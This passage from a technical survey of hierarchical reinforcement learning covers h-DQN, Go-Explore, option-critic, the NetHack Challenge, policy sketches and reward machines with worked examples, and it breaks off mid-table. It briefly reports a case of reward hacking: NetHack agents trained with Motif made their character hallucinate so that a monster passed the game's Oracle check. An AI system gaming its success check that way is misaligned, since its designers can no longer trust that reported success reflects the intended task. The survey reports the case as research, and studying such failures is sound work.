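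Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, answered with a two-level learner called h-DQN. An upper network, the meta-controller, looks at the screen and picks an object as a goal g. A lower network, the controller, receives the screen and the goal's location, and chooses actions until the explorer reaches the object or dies. The two networks learn toward different targets:

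controller: r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g)

meta-controller: F + γ max Q₂(s′, g′)

Here r is an internal reward for reaching the chosen object, and F is the number of game points the agent collected while pursuing it. The controller can therefore learn to climb a ladder before the agent has scored any points.

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the idea on a chain of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and each attempt ends when it reaches state 1. It earns 1 if it has visited state 6 on the way and 0.01 otherwise. Moving right succeeds half the time; otherwise the agent moves left. An agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 in one attempt out of five, so the best possible average is about 0.21. Ordinary Q-learning ended up averaging 0.01. The two-level learner, which could take any state as a goal, averaged about 0.13.

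For Montezuma's Revenge, Kulkarni and colleagues built a custom object detector and gave every goal the form "reach this object". The meta-controller learned the order of the goals. After 2.3 million steps of practice on random goals and 2 million of joint training, the agent earned about 400 points per attempt, the value of the key and one door. Kulkarni and colleagues wrote that to solve the whole game, the system would also need to discover objects automatically, remember past events and interrupt a subtask partway through.

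Later progress came mainly from better exploration. Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues, 2018) adds a reward for unfamiliar screens. One network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large on screens the agent has rarely seen, and the agent receives this error as a bonus. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) report in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that this method had the best average score before their own work, 11,347 points. The method had completed the first level in one of ten tries.

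Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there. It then trains a network to repeat the best routes reliably. The basic version tells situations apart by comparing heavily shrunken images of the screen. A second version uses facts that the designers chose: the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys held. In the full 2019 report, the basic version averaged over 43,000 points and the second version over 650,000.

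Agent57 had no such facts and could not restore saved states. DeepMind (2020) introduced it as the first agent to score above the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. It combines rewards for novelty with a mechanism that learns how strongly to explore in each game.

| Learner | What designers supplied for this game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Nothing | 0 |
| h-DQN | An object detector and the form of the goals | About 400 |
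| Random network distillation | Nothing | 11,347 |
| Go-Explore, basic | Nothing, but it could restore saved states | Over 43,000 |
| Go-Explore, informed | Position, room, level and keys, plus saved states | Over 650,000 |
| Agent57 | Nothing | 9,352 |

The learners that got past the first room had no written list of subtasks, so the game does not require one. Knowledge of the game still helped, and giving Go-Explore four facts about the explorer's situation raised its score about fifteenfold.

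### Hierarchies that agents learn for themselves

Some researchers wanted to keep the hierarchy and remove the designer. Bacon, Harb and Precup, in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017), let a network learn both the subpolicy of each option and the rule for stopping it. The designer chooses only the number of options. After each step, the learner compares the value of continuing the current option, Q(s, o), with the value V(s) of choosing freely among all of them. If the difference

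A = Q(s, o) − V(s)

is negative, it raises the probability of stopping, and if the difference is positive it lowers it.

If a learner always chooses the best option, V(s) equals the largest Q-value, so A can never be positive. Suppose two options are worth 0.8 and 0.7. The agent becomes more likely to stop the second, where A is −0.1, but no less likely to stop the first, where A is 0. Over time the options tend to shrink to single steps. Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a small constant to A. With a constant of 0.01, the agent keeps running the best option and still drops the other. This works, but the length of the subtasks then depends on a number the designer picked.

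Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind published FeUdal Networks in 2017. In this system, a manager sets a direction in a learned summary of the state, and a worker earns a bonus for moving that way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the system left the first room much sooner than an ordinary recurrent network and scored up to 2,600 points. It scored well above h-DQN and didn't need an object detector, but agents trained with novelty rewards scored far higher a year later. The manager's directions have no names, so a person can't read them as a plan.

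### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Researchers stated some of their reasons for the shift. In their work on Atari games, Mnih and colleagues wrote that hand-made features had limited earlier systems, and that learned features had just transformed image and speech recognition. They also stated their goal of a single general algorithm. Berner and colleagues explained why they kept some scripts.

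It is less certain why people stopped writing hierarchies. The papers on DQN and OpenAI Five do not compare their learners with MAXQ or ALisp, so they do not show that the older methods performed worse. Sutton suggests that researchers build in their own knowledge because it is satisfying, but this is an experienced researcher's judgment, not a survey finding. Researchers most likely turned to benchmarks that did not allow written hierarchies, though this is inferred from the benchmarks' rules and the timing.

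### The NetHack Challenge

A 2021 competition on the 1987 game NetHack directly compared learned agents with hand-written ("symbolic") bots. The player has to descend through about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. Death is final, and every new game has a different dungeon. Winning takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The game draws its world in text symbols, so a program can identify monsters and objects without computer vision. Entrants could submit either kind of program or a mixture, and the organizers ran each submission from the finalists on 4,096 games.

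Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that symbolic bots took the top three places. The best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, and its best single game scored about five times as high as that entry's best. The neural entry, by the team RAPH, was a hybrid in which hand-written rules chose among skills for eating, exploring and managing items, and a trained network handled only fighting. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than four times, probably because they left out the hybrid.

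The winning bot, AutoAscend, is built from strategies that can interrupt one another. It stops exploring a level to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting when it needs emergency healing. It eats safe fresh corpses until full, eats its stored rations when hungry, and prays when fainting, but at most once every 500 turns. In a fight, it scores 34 simplified actions with a hand-written formula and takes the one with the best score. Its developers suggested that reinforcement learning could later replace that formula, which would turn the bot into something close to a partial program.

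The best purely neural team, from the company Kakao Brain, trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps. It too had to design some structure by hand, splitting the keyboard's 113 actions into action types, directions and items, and writing special rewards for five of the character classes.

Hambro and colleagues attribute the result to how easily programmers could write down strategies, such as finding a particular town. Neural agents rarely discover such strategies when there are many actions and few rewards, and nobody had a good way to give them the advice in the game's player-written guides. The comparison is limited because it measured points, and some teams kept their characters on the first levels to protect their scores. The winner's median score was 5,300 points, while human games that end in victory average 6.98 million.

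Piterbarg and colleagues then tested whether a network could learn the written structure. They modified AutoAscend to record which strategy was active at each step and trained networks on the recordings. Their best agent, which also used a hierarchy of actions, raised the median score of purely neural agents by 127% when it learned from recordings alone and by 25% when it also played the game. It still scored below the best symbolic bots, and more data and larger networks alone did not close the gap.

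### NetHack and similar games in 2026

In 2026 researchers still use NetHack as a hard test, now mostly for language models. It is one of six games in BALROG, a benchmark for agents built on these models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with BabyAI, a BALROG grid game that simple reinforcement learning could easily solve. In NetHack it is hard to tell which past actions led to success or failure, and human players can take years to master it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports BALROG's measure of progress toward winning as its main result, because an agent can gain game points without getting closer to winning.

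Language models have also supplied the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes Motif, a 2024 system that trained NetHack agents on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress. On a task that requires finding a character called the Oracle, the agent succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time. It had learned to make its character hallucinate so that a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which passed the game's check for success.

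Designers still write structure by hand around language models. *PRO-LONG* (2026) improves coding agents on NetHack by giving them a log of past play that they can search with code. One of its comparison systems, Glyphbox, was built for NetHack and gives a language model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring levels.

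## Policy sketches, which give only the names of subtasks

A task graph or partial program has to describe its subtasks in terms the agent can detect. The option-critic learns subtasks without such descriptions, but no designer chooses or names them. In 2017 Andreas and colleagues published a method between these two, in which each task comes with a policy sketch, a short ordered list of subtask names such as "get wood, use toolshed" for making planks. The learner gets no definition of the names, no reward for getting wood and no signal that a subtask is complete. It can only detect that the same name appears in several tasks.

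Their main test is a crafting game on a grid, inspired by Minecraft. The agent collects raw materials and combines them at crafting stations, and it earns a reward only for the finished item. Andreas and colleagues wrote a sketch for each of its ten tasks. In the table, a material such as "wood" is short for "get wood", and a station or tool such as "toolshed" is short for "use toolshed":

| Item to produce | Sketch, shortened |
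|---|---|
| Plank | wood, toolshed |
| Stick | wood, workbench |
| Cloth | grass, factory |
| Rope | grass, toolshed |
| Bridge | iron, wood, factory |
| Bed | wood, toolshed, grass, workbench |
| Axe | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed |
| Shears | wood, workbench, iron, workbench |
| Gold | iron, wood, factory, bridge |
| Gem | wood, workbench, iron, toolshed, axe |

The sketches have 32 entries drawn from eight names, and they are all the designer writes about how the tasks break down.

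### One network for each name

Each name has a small neural network, called a subpolicy, and all tasks that include the name share it. The network takes a description of the current state and outputs a probability for each ordinary action and for one extra action, STOP. The agent follows the first name's subpolicy until it draws STOP, then moves to the next name. If a subpolicy gave STOP a probability of 0.1 in every state, it would run for nine ordinary actions on average. A trained subpolicy can vary this probability with the state, so "get wood" can stop almost certainly once the agent has wood. In the terms of Sutton and colleagues, a subpolicy is an option that can start in any state and learns when to stop.

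A subtask's name acquires its meaning through training. Suppose the agent starts with random networks and practices only on planks. Sometimes it picks up wood, reaches the toolshed and uses it by chance. The reward then makes every action along the way more likely, including the STOP between the two subtasks, but does not depend on where that STOP fell. So the network for "get wood" could learn to collect the wood and also walk to the toolshed, leaving only the last action to "use toolshed".

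The sketch for sticks also starts with "get wood" but continues with "use workbench", so a "get wood" policy that goes on to the toolshed wastes time on that task. With γ = 0.9, each wasted step reduces the discounted reward by 10%. Both tasks reinforce the steps up to picking up the wood, but only one reinforces the walk to the toolshed afterwards.

The two tasks do not guarantee this meaning, because "get wood" could also stop at once if the networks for both stations learned to fetch wood themselves. But each station's network would then have to learn the same skill separately. A shared "get wood" network can be trained on it in eight of the ten tasks, so it will probably learn the skill first.

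### One critic for each task

The subpolicies learn by policy gradient. For the subpolicy πₙ that belongs to name n, the direction of change is

∇J = Σₜ Σᵢ ∇ log πₙ(aᵢ | sᵢ) · (qᵢ − cₜ(sᵢ))

The first sum is over the tasks t whose sketches contain the name, and the second is over the steps i at which that subpolicy was in control. The return qᵢ is as before, but each task, rather than each subpolicy, has its own baseline cₜ, also called the critic.

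A critic for each subpolicy would have no single correct value to learn, because the return after "get wood" depends on what the agent is making. If the agent is beside a tree and five steps from finishing a plank, the return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it is in the same place but 21 steps from reaching a gem, the return is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A shared critic trained equally on both cases would predict about 0.39. Nearly every action in the plank task would then look better than expected, and nearly every action in the gem task worse, whether or not it was a good way to get wood. These errors cancel on average, but they add noise that slows learning.

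The choice of critic, which serves as the baseline, made a large difference. Andreas and colleagues report an average reward of 0.40 with a baseline for each subpolicy and 0.89 with one for each task. They also compared baselines that depended on different inputs. The one that depended on both the state and the task did best, followed by those that depended on only one of the two. A single constant did worst, reaching less than half the performance of the best baseline after 3 million episodes.

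### From short sketches to long ones

The agent begins with the tasks that have the shortest sketches. Once its average reward is at least 0.8 on each, it adds the tasks whose sketches are one name longer. In the crafting game, it starts with planks, sticks, cloth and rope, then adds the bridge, then the tasks with four-name sketches, and finally the gem.

The agent picks each available task with probability proportional to 1 minus its average reward on that task. If it averages 0.7 on planks and 0.1 on rope, the weights are 0.3 and 0.9, so rope gets three quarters of the practice. Andreas and colleagues found that ordering tasks by length and weighting them by reward each sped up learning, and that using both worked best.

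This schedule requires tasks that range in difficulty and share subtask names. A designer with a single long task would first have to invent easier ones. The sketch alone does not solve the problem of sparse reward, because the agent still has to find the reward by chance in each task whose sketch has two names.

### Results in three environments

The second environment was a maze of rooms, some with locked doors, and its sketches listed directions such as "left, down". In the third, a simulated four-legged robot had to follow a narrow winding path along a cliff. It had to learn to walk by controlling its joints, and its sketches also listed directions, such as "north, east". Unlike the crafting agent, the robot also earned small rewards for progress and lost reward for falling off.

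Andreas and colleagues compared their modular learner with four others. The "independent" learner trains a separate policy for each task, without sketches. The "joint" learner trains one policy for all tasks and takes the whole sketch as an extra input. The option-critic learns its own subpolicies. The "Q automaton", modeled on abstract machines, uses one network to estimate Q-values from the state and the name of the current subtask. The modular learner reached a substantially higher average reward than the others in all three environments.

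In the crafting game they also held out two tasks, the bed and the axe, and trained on the other eight. In the zero-shot test, the agent received the sketch for a held-out task and had to carry it out without further learning. In the adaptation test, it received no sketch and had to find a sequence of names by trial and error, using its trained subpolicies as actions. The shares of tasks completed were:

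| Learner | All ten tasks | Zero-shot | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.01 | – |
| Independent | 0.44 | – | 0.01 |
| Option-critic | 0.47 | – | 0.42 |
| Modular | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The joint learner had the same sketches as the modular learner but did only slightly better than the independent learner, which had none. The modular learner's gain therefore came from using the names to divide the policy into shared parts, and hardly at all from the information in the sketches. In the adaptation test, even the option-critic's unnamed subpolicies worked much better than starting from scratch.

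The zero-shot result is weaker evidence of recombining subpolicies than it looks, because only one of the two tasks requires a new combination. The sketch for the axe is identical to the first four names of the sketch for the gem, which the agent had practiced. The bed does require a new combination, since no training task uses the workbench straight after getting grass. If the two tasks counted equally, the agent must have made the bed in at least 54% of attempts to average 0.77, even if it always made the axe, and that would be a real success on this one task.

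The Q automaton's lower reward does not show whether Andreas and colleagues' objection to a single Q-function is right, because the two systems also use different learning rules. None of the learners received a reward for completing subtasks in the crafting game, so the experiments do not measure how much performance a designer gives up by leaving the subtask names undefined.

### What a list of names cannot express

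A sketch is one fixed sequence, so it cannot include conditions or loops, such as building a bridge only if water blocks the way or collecting wood until the agent has enough. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (2018) criticizes sketch methods for supporting only subtasks that run one after another. A sketch also fixes an order that the task may not require. The bridge needs both iron and wood, and a reward machine can let the agent collect them in either order.

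Later work gave learners instructions with conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning of Implicit and Explicit Control Flow in Instructions* (2021), an agent in a similar crafting world follows instructions that depend on, for example, whether there is more iron than gold. The agent has to work out how far through the instructions it is, because its observations don't show this. *ProTo* (2021) tests agents on written programs with more than 80 tokens, or with more than four "if" or "while" statements.

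Policy sketches are also limited because their subtask names are undefined. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) points out that the names have no meaning except that equal names stand for the same task, so no compiler can turn a sketch into a reward function. The designer has to supply the reward separately. The name "get wood" also doesn't guarantee that the corresponding network gets wood, just as Andre and Russell's "navigation" routine did not always navigate.

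### Sketches combined with demonstrations

If someone can show the agent what to do, it no longer has to find the reward by chance. Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, train subpolicies from recorded demonstrations, each with a sketch but no marks showing where one subtask ends and the next begins. A 20-step demonstration with a four-name sketch can be divided in 969 ways. TACO considers all of them at once, by computing the likelihood A(i, k) that the first i steps happened as recorded and that the k-th name is in control at step i:

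A(i, k) = πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ) · [A(i−1, k−1) · πₖ₋₁(STOP | sᵢ) + A(i−1, k) · (1 − πₖ(STOP | sᵢ))]

The first term in the bracket covers the case where the previous subpolicy has just stopped, and the second term covers the case where the current one continues. Training raises the likelihood of the whole demonstration, so the subpolicies and the division into subtasks improve together.

In the crafting game, TACO assigned 95.6% of steps to the right subtask, compared with 57.1% for the better of two methods that divided the demonstrations first and trained the subpolicies afterward. Shiarlis and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to enter four-digit codes and tested it on five-digit ones. With at least 1,000 demonstrations, TACO did better than training on demonstrations with every subtask boundary marked, possibly because considering many divisions reduces overfitting.

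Mu, Goel and Brunskill (2019), in *PLOTS*, used even less information than a sketch gives, only one sequence of observations, such as the notes of a piano piece, with no record of the actions behind them. Their learner was about 100 times faster than policy-gradient methods, but it works only where actions have predictable results. Adding a sketch made it faster still, but so did guessing that some action sequences would repeat. On tasks with this much repetition, the learner could get much of the benefit of a sketch without being given one.

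### Sketches the agent writes itself

All these methods except PLOTS without a sketch need a person to write a list of subtasks for each task. In *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (Yang, Inala and colleagues, 2021), the agent works out the list itself. The crafting agent sees only the area around it, so it predicts several possible versions of the rest of the map. A solver then looks for a sequence of subtasks that reaches the goal in as many of these versions as possible. The agent follows the sequence for a fixed number of steps, then plans again using what it has seen. In one example, it first tries "get gem", finds no gem nearby, and switches to a six-step plan that includes making an axe to break through a stone barrier.

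The agent did about as well as one with hand-written programs. But the solver needs a definition of what each subtask achieves, so the designer writes a logical formula for every name. The formula for "get wood", for example, specifies that the subtask adds one piece of wood to the inventory and removes one from the map. The designer writes these formulas once for the whole game instead of a list for each task.

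In *Ask Your Humans*, Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020) replaced the fixed subtask names with ordinary English. They criticized sketches because someone has to write one by hand for every task, including new tasks at test time. They added doors, keys and items in different materials to the crafting game, and paid online workers to play it while typing an instruction before each stage. This produced 5,601 games on 14 tasks. One network learned to write the next instruction and another to act on it, first by imitating the workers and then from reward.

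The agent succeeded 69% of the time on average on 35 tasks it had never practiced, compared with 55% for an agent trained the same way without language. On the two-step tasks, the two agents' success rates were 98% and 81%. The agent trained with language succeeded less than half the time on the unseen five-step tasks.

Most demonstrations come without written instructions. *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language* (Sharma, Torralba and Andreas, 2021) used descriptions for only 10% of the demonstrations in ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. Its method repeatedly divides the demonstrations into segments, writes an English description for each unlabeled segment, and retrains its networks on the result. One network then writes subtasks for a new goal, and another carries out each subtask until it produces STOP, as in the original sketches. The method completed about as many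 tasks as the best systems of the time. *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (2022) applies a similar idea to a single demonstration. One module describes the demonstration in text, and others turn that description into instructions and actions.

### Ordered lists in 2026

By 2026, general-purpose language models could write such lists from a description or a recording. *RDA* (2026) gives a model the task instruction, the environment's code and an image, and asks for about five subtasks for a simple task or ten for a long one. These subtasks guide a reinforcement learner. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a model uses one robot demonstration to list the stages in order, which arm performs each, and what the finished task looks like. The list leaves out coordinates so that it also fits other layouts. *MetaDecomp* (2026) relaxes the fixed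 order of the original sketches by revising its list of instructions using feedback from the agent that follows them.

These lists use words that a pretrained model already understands, at least in general, but the words can still fail to produce the intended behavior. In *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) studied this with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a command in words into robot movements. The robot grasped a spoon when a command mentioned a hammer, but commands such as "move right" got it to the hammer.

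Their learner treats commands as actions, much as the 2017 adaptation test did with subtask names. A second model proposes up to 100 commands, and the learner estimates a Q-value for each in the current situation. On several tasks where the robot model almost never succeeded with the original instruction, the learner raised the success rate to as much as 80% within 60 to 100 attempts. On the physical robot, it also started with three demonstrations per task. The learner did much better than a model that chose commands from its memory of earlier attempts, without reinforcement learning. In simulation, four of the ten tasks remained unsolved by any method tested.

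## Reward machines, which write the reward as a finite-state machine

With a policy sketch, the designer still has to program the reward separately, for example as a function that returns 1 when it detects the finished item. The learner sees only the numbers this function returns. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the function's code. A designer may not know exactly how an environment works, but someone has to program the reward, even for a robot in the real world, and can show that code to the learner.

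Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues proposed the reward machine in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a way to write this code in a form that a learner can use. Their 2022 journal article, the one with the office floor, simplified the definition and added new learning methods and experiments.

### Events, states and rewards

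A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads high-level events and decides which reward the agent receives. The events are propositions, which are named conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "at the coffee machine". A labelling function L(s, a, s′) reports which propositions are true after the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The designer writes the labelling function and the machine, which has these parts:

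- a finite set of states U with a starting state u₀, and a set F of terminal states that end the task
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in u and the propositions in the set σ are true
- a reward rule δᵣ(u), which gives the reward function r(s, a, s′) that applies while the machine is in u

In a "simple" reward machine, the reward is just a number that depends on u and σ. A simple machine for the coffee task needs two states besides the terminal ones:

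| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee machine, no decoration | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office, no decoration | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

Suppose the agent walks into the office, leaves to get coffee, and comes back. On the first visit, the reward machine is in the state "no coffee", so the agent earns 0. Getting coffee moves the reward machine to "has coffee", and the second visit ends the task with a reward of 1. If the agent's state is only its square, the reward is non-Markovian, because the same step into the office earned 0 the first time and 1 the second.

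The reward becomes Markovian again if the learner works with pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Before the task ends, the pairs change with probability

p(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The pairs of environment state and machine state form an ordinary MDP, called the product of the environment and the machine. On the floor of 100 squares it needs 800 Q-values, as many as flat Q-learning, so the machine saves no memory here. The machine helps because the learner knows the rules for how the machine's state changes, and can work out what the machine would have done in a situation the agent was never in.

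The reward machine also doesn't restrict which actions the agent can take. The partial program for the same errand prevented the agent from stepping onto a decoration, but here the agent can still do so, and only the lost reward discourages it.

Writing the labelling function can take as much work as writing the machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the function by labelling the machine's edges with formulas over the raw observation, such as a condition on the agent's coordinates. The methods below keep the labelling function and assume it is always correct.

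### Regular languages and temporal logic

A reward that depends only on the current step needs a machine with one state. With more states, the reward can depend on the agent's history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can tell the relevant histories apart. This covers loops such as patrolling, conditions, subtasks in any order, and rules such as never stepping on a decoration. A machine can check that the agent delivered three parcels by using one state for each count, but a finite machine can't count without a limit, so it can't check that the agent delivered as many parcels as it collected if that number could be anything.

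Drawing a machine by hand becomes error-prone as tasks grow. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, let the designer write the task in a formal language and compile it into a reward machine. One such language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words about time to ordinary logic: "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". Their formula for making a bridge is

eventually(wood and eventually(factory)) and eventually(iron and eventually(factory))

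where "wood" means that the agent has just picked up wood, and "factory" that it has just used the factory. To compile the formula by hand, write down after each event what still has to happen, and treat each different remainder as a state. After the agent gets wood, the first half of the formula requires only a later use of the factory. The second half already requires the factory after iron, so the whole remainder is "eventually(iron and eventually(factory))". The same reasoning gives the other states:

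| Still to happen | After wood | After iron | After factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and iron in any order, then factory | Iron, then factory | Wood, then factory | No change |
| Iron, then factory | No change | Factory | No change |
| Wood, then factory | Factory | No change | No change |
| Factory | No change | No change | Nothing |

The result is a deterministic finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a sequence of events. The designer turns it into a reward machine by attaching a reward of 1 to the step that completes the task.

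The general construction gives the reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. If the episode continued after the bridge was finished, the agent would receive another 1 at each step. For the coffee task, Camacho and colleagues prevent this by adding a clause that requires that once the agent has coffee, it reaches the office only at the last step.

In the worst case, compiling a formula produces an automaton whose number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, although existing tools work well in practice. If a designer attaches separate rewards to several formulas, the combined machine can have as many states as the product of the individual automata's state counts, so three automata with five states each could give 125 states.

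Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, and some of its formulas have no equivalent reward machine. For example, *always eventually visit the mail room* is a condition on an endless run, so no finite history can show whether it is met. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore ranks reward machines as less expressive than LTL. For finite sequences, reward machines are more expressive, because finite automata can describe some patterns that LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, cannot, such as a condition that must hold at every second step.

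### Counters, stacks and alternative plans

Several extensions give the machine more memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. In one of its tasks, the agent visits a cell marked A until the mark changes to B, visits B once, and then visits C as many times as it visited A. A machine with counters needs only two non-terminal states for any number of visits, while ordinary reward machines need a separate version for each number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) counts using the memory built into an existing monitoring language.

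Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, added a stack to the reward machine. The stack can grow without limit, but the machine can read only the latest entry. This suits a task in which an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return the way it came, because the machine can store the agent's moves and remove them in reverse order. An agent that saw only the latest entry when choosing its moves learned the task in mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares. An agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5-by-5 maze, probably because the number of possible stacks is so large.

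A machine can also be too narrow because its designer left out good ways of doing the task. A learner is usually guaranteed to find the best policy for the machine, but that is of little use if the machine requires iron before wood and the wood is nearer. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) builds the machine from all the plans that reach a goal, so that the agent can make a bridge from iron or from rope. In three crafting tasks, agents with this machine eventually earned more reward than agents with a machine based on a single plan, but learned more slowly. On one map, the agent that could collect either gold or a gem took the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching gold by a rope bridge needed 63, and one restricted to reaching it by an iron bridge still failed after 10 million training steps.

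### Several updates from one step

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run an ordinary method such as Q-learning on the pairs (s, u). Toro Icarte and colleagues use this as their baseline and call it the cross-product method. The agent observes the machine's current state but does not use the machine's rules.

Their main method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does use them. After each real step from s to s′, the learner goes through every machine state u and calculates what the machine would have done from there. It then makes one Q-learning update for each:

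Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a) ]

Here u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) is the machine state that would have followed, and r is the reward the agent would have received. If u′ is terminal, the target is just r.

Suppose an agent without coffee walks east through two squares, X and Y, into the office. All Q-values start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The step from Y into the office earns no reward, so its value without coffee stays at zero. With coffee, the same step would have ended the task with a reward of 1, so the learner raises its value with coffee to 0.5. When the agent repeats the walk, still without coffee, the step from X leads to Y, which is now worth 0.5 with coffee. The learner therefore raises the with-coffee value of the step from X to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225.

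| Step | Assumed machine state | Value after first walk | Value after second walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | No coffee | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | Has coffee | 0 | 0.225 |
| Y to office | No coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Y to office | Has coffee | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The baseline would have updated only the two "no coffee" rows, and all its values would still be zero. With CRM, the agent learns the way to the office before it has ever picked up coffee.

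These imagined updates are valid because holding coffee does not change where a step east leads. If coffee slowed the agent down, the environment state s would have to include whether the agent was holding it. As long as s contains everything that affects movement, the imagined experiences follow the environment's true transition probabilities. Tabular Q-learning with CRM therefore converges to an optimal policy under the usual condition that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

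The 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), makes the same updates but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. The two methods are identical when the Q-functions are stored in tables, but with neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is also easier to add to other learners, because it only puts extra experiences into the memory they train from.

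Later systems apply the same idea to other kinds of memory. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to the machine, for tasks with deadlines or minimum waiting times, and calculates what would have happened at other clock readings. On a taxi task and a frozen-lake task, these extra updates led to significantly higher returns and shorter episodes. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines CRM with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the place the agent reached had been its goal. The combination yields 2|Q| artificial experiences for each real one, where |Q| is the number of states in the machine.

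### One option for each edge

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains an option for each pair of connected machine states to move the machine from one to the other. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state.

A reward machine for delivering both coffee and mail has states for holding neither, only coffee, only mail, and both. Five edges move the task forward: getting coffee first, getting mail first, getting mail after coffee, getting coffee after mail, and delivering both. The full version of HRM has nine options, one for each of these edges and one for staying in each of the four states. Toro Icarte and colleagues left out the four options for staying in a state in their experiments. The higher-level policy can learn to get the nearer item first. Each option is trained on the machine's normal reward plus a bonus for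 reaching its target state, and it ends as soon as the machine changes state. Like CRM, HRM updates all the options after every step, including those the agent was not following.

The bonus makes learning easier because the agent can receive it before finishing the whole task, but it also makes the options myopic. In the earlier errand with two coffee machines, A was two steps from the start and nine from the office, while B was four steps from the start and three from the office. With a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.9, reaching A is worth 0.9 and reaching B is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the coffee option goes to A. The whole errand, however, is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, through A and 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, through B. CRM learns to choose B because its value for getting coffee includes the value of what follows. HRM's higher-level policy cannot correct the mistake because it has only one option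 for getting coffee.

This is again the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that QRM avoids this problem because the update in one machine state uses the value of the next machine state. A designer could reduce it for HRM by treating the two coffee machines as different events that lead to different machine states. The higher-level policy could then choose between two coffee options, but the designer would have to know in advance that the difference between the machines mattered.

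### Shaping rewards from the machine

For potential-based shaping, Camacho and colleagues calculate the potential from a simple reward machine without training. They treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen at will, and find the value v(u) of each machine state by value iteration, updating the values repeatedly until they stop changing.

In the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, the best event after "has coffee" is reaching the office, so that state is worth 1. The best event in "no coffee" is getting coffee, which earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1, so "no coffee" is worth 0.9. The potential is the negative of this value: −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee, and 0 in every terminal state. The extra reward γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) is then as follows:

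| Step | Original reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wander without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Get coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| Wander with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The negative sign is meant to draw the agent toward later stages, since each step after getting coffee earns 0.1 and each step before it only 0.09. It also has the odd result that breaking a decoration earns a large reward. Adding up whole episodes shows why this does no harm to the best policy:

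| Episode | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Break a decoration on the first step | 0 | 0.9 |
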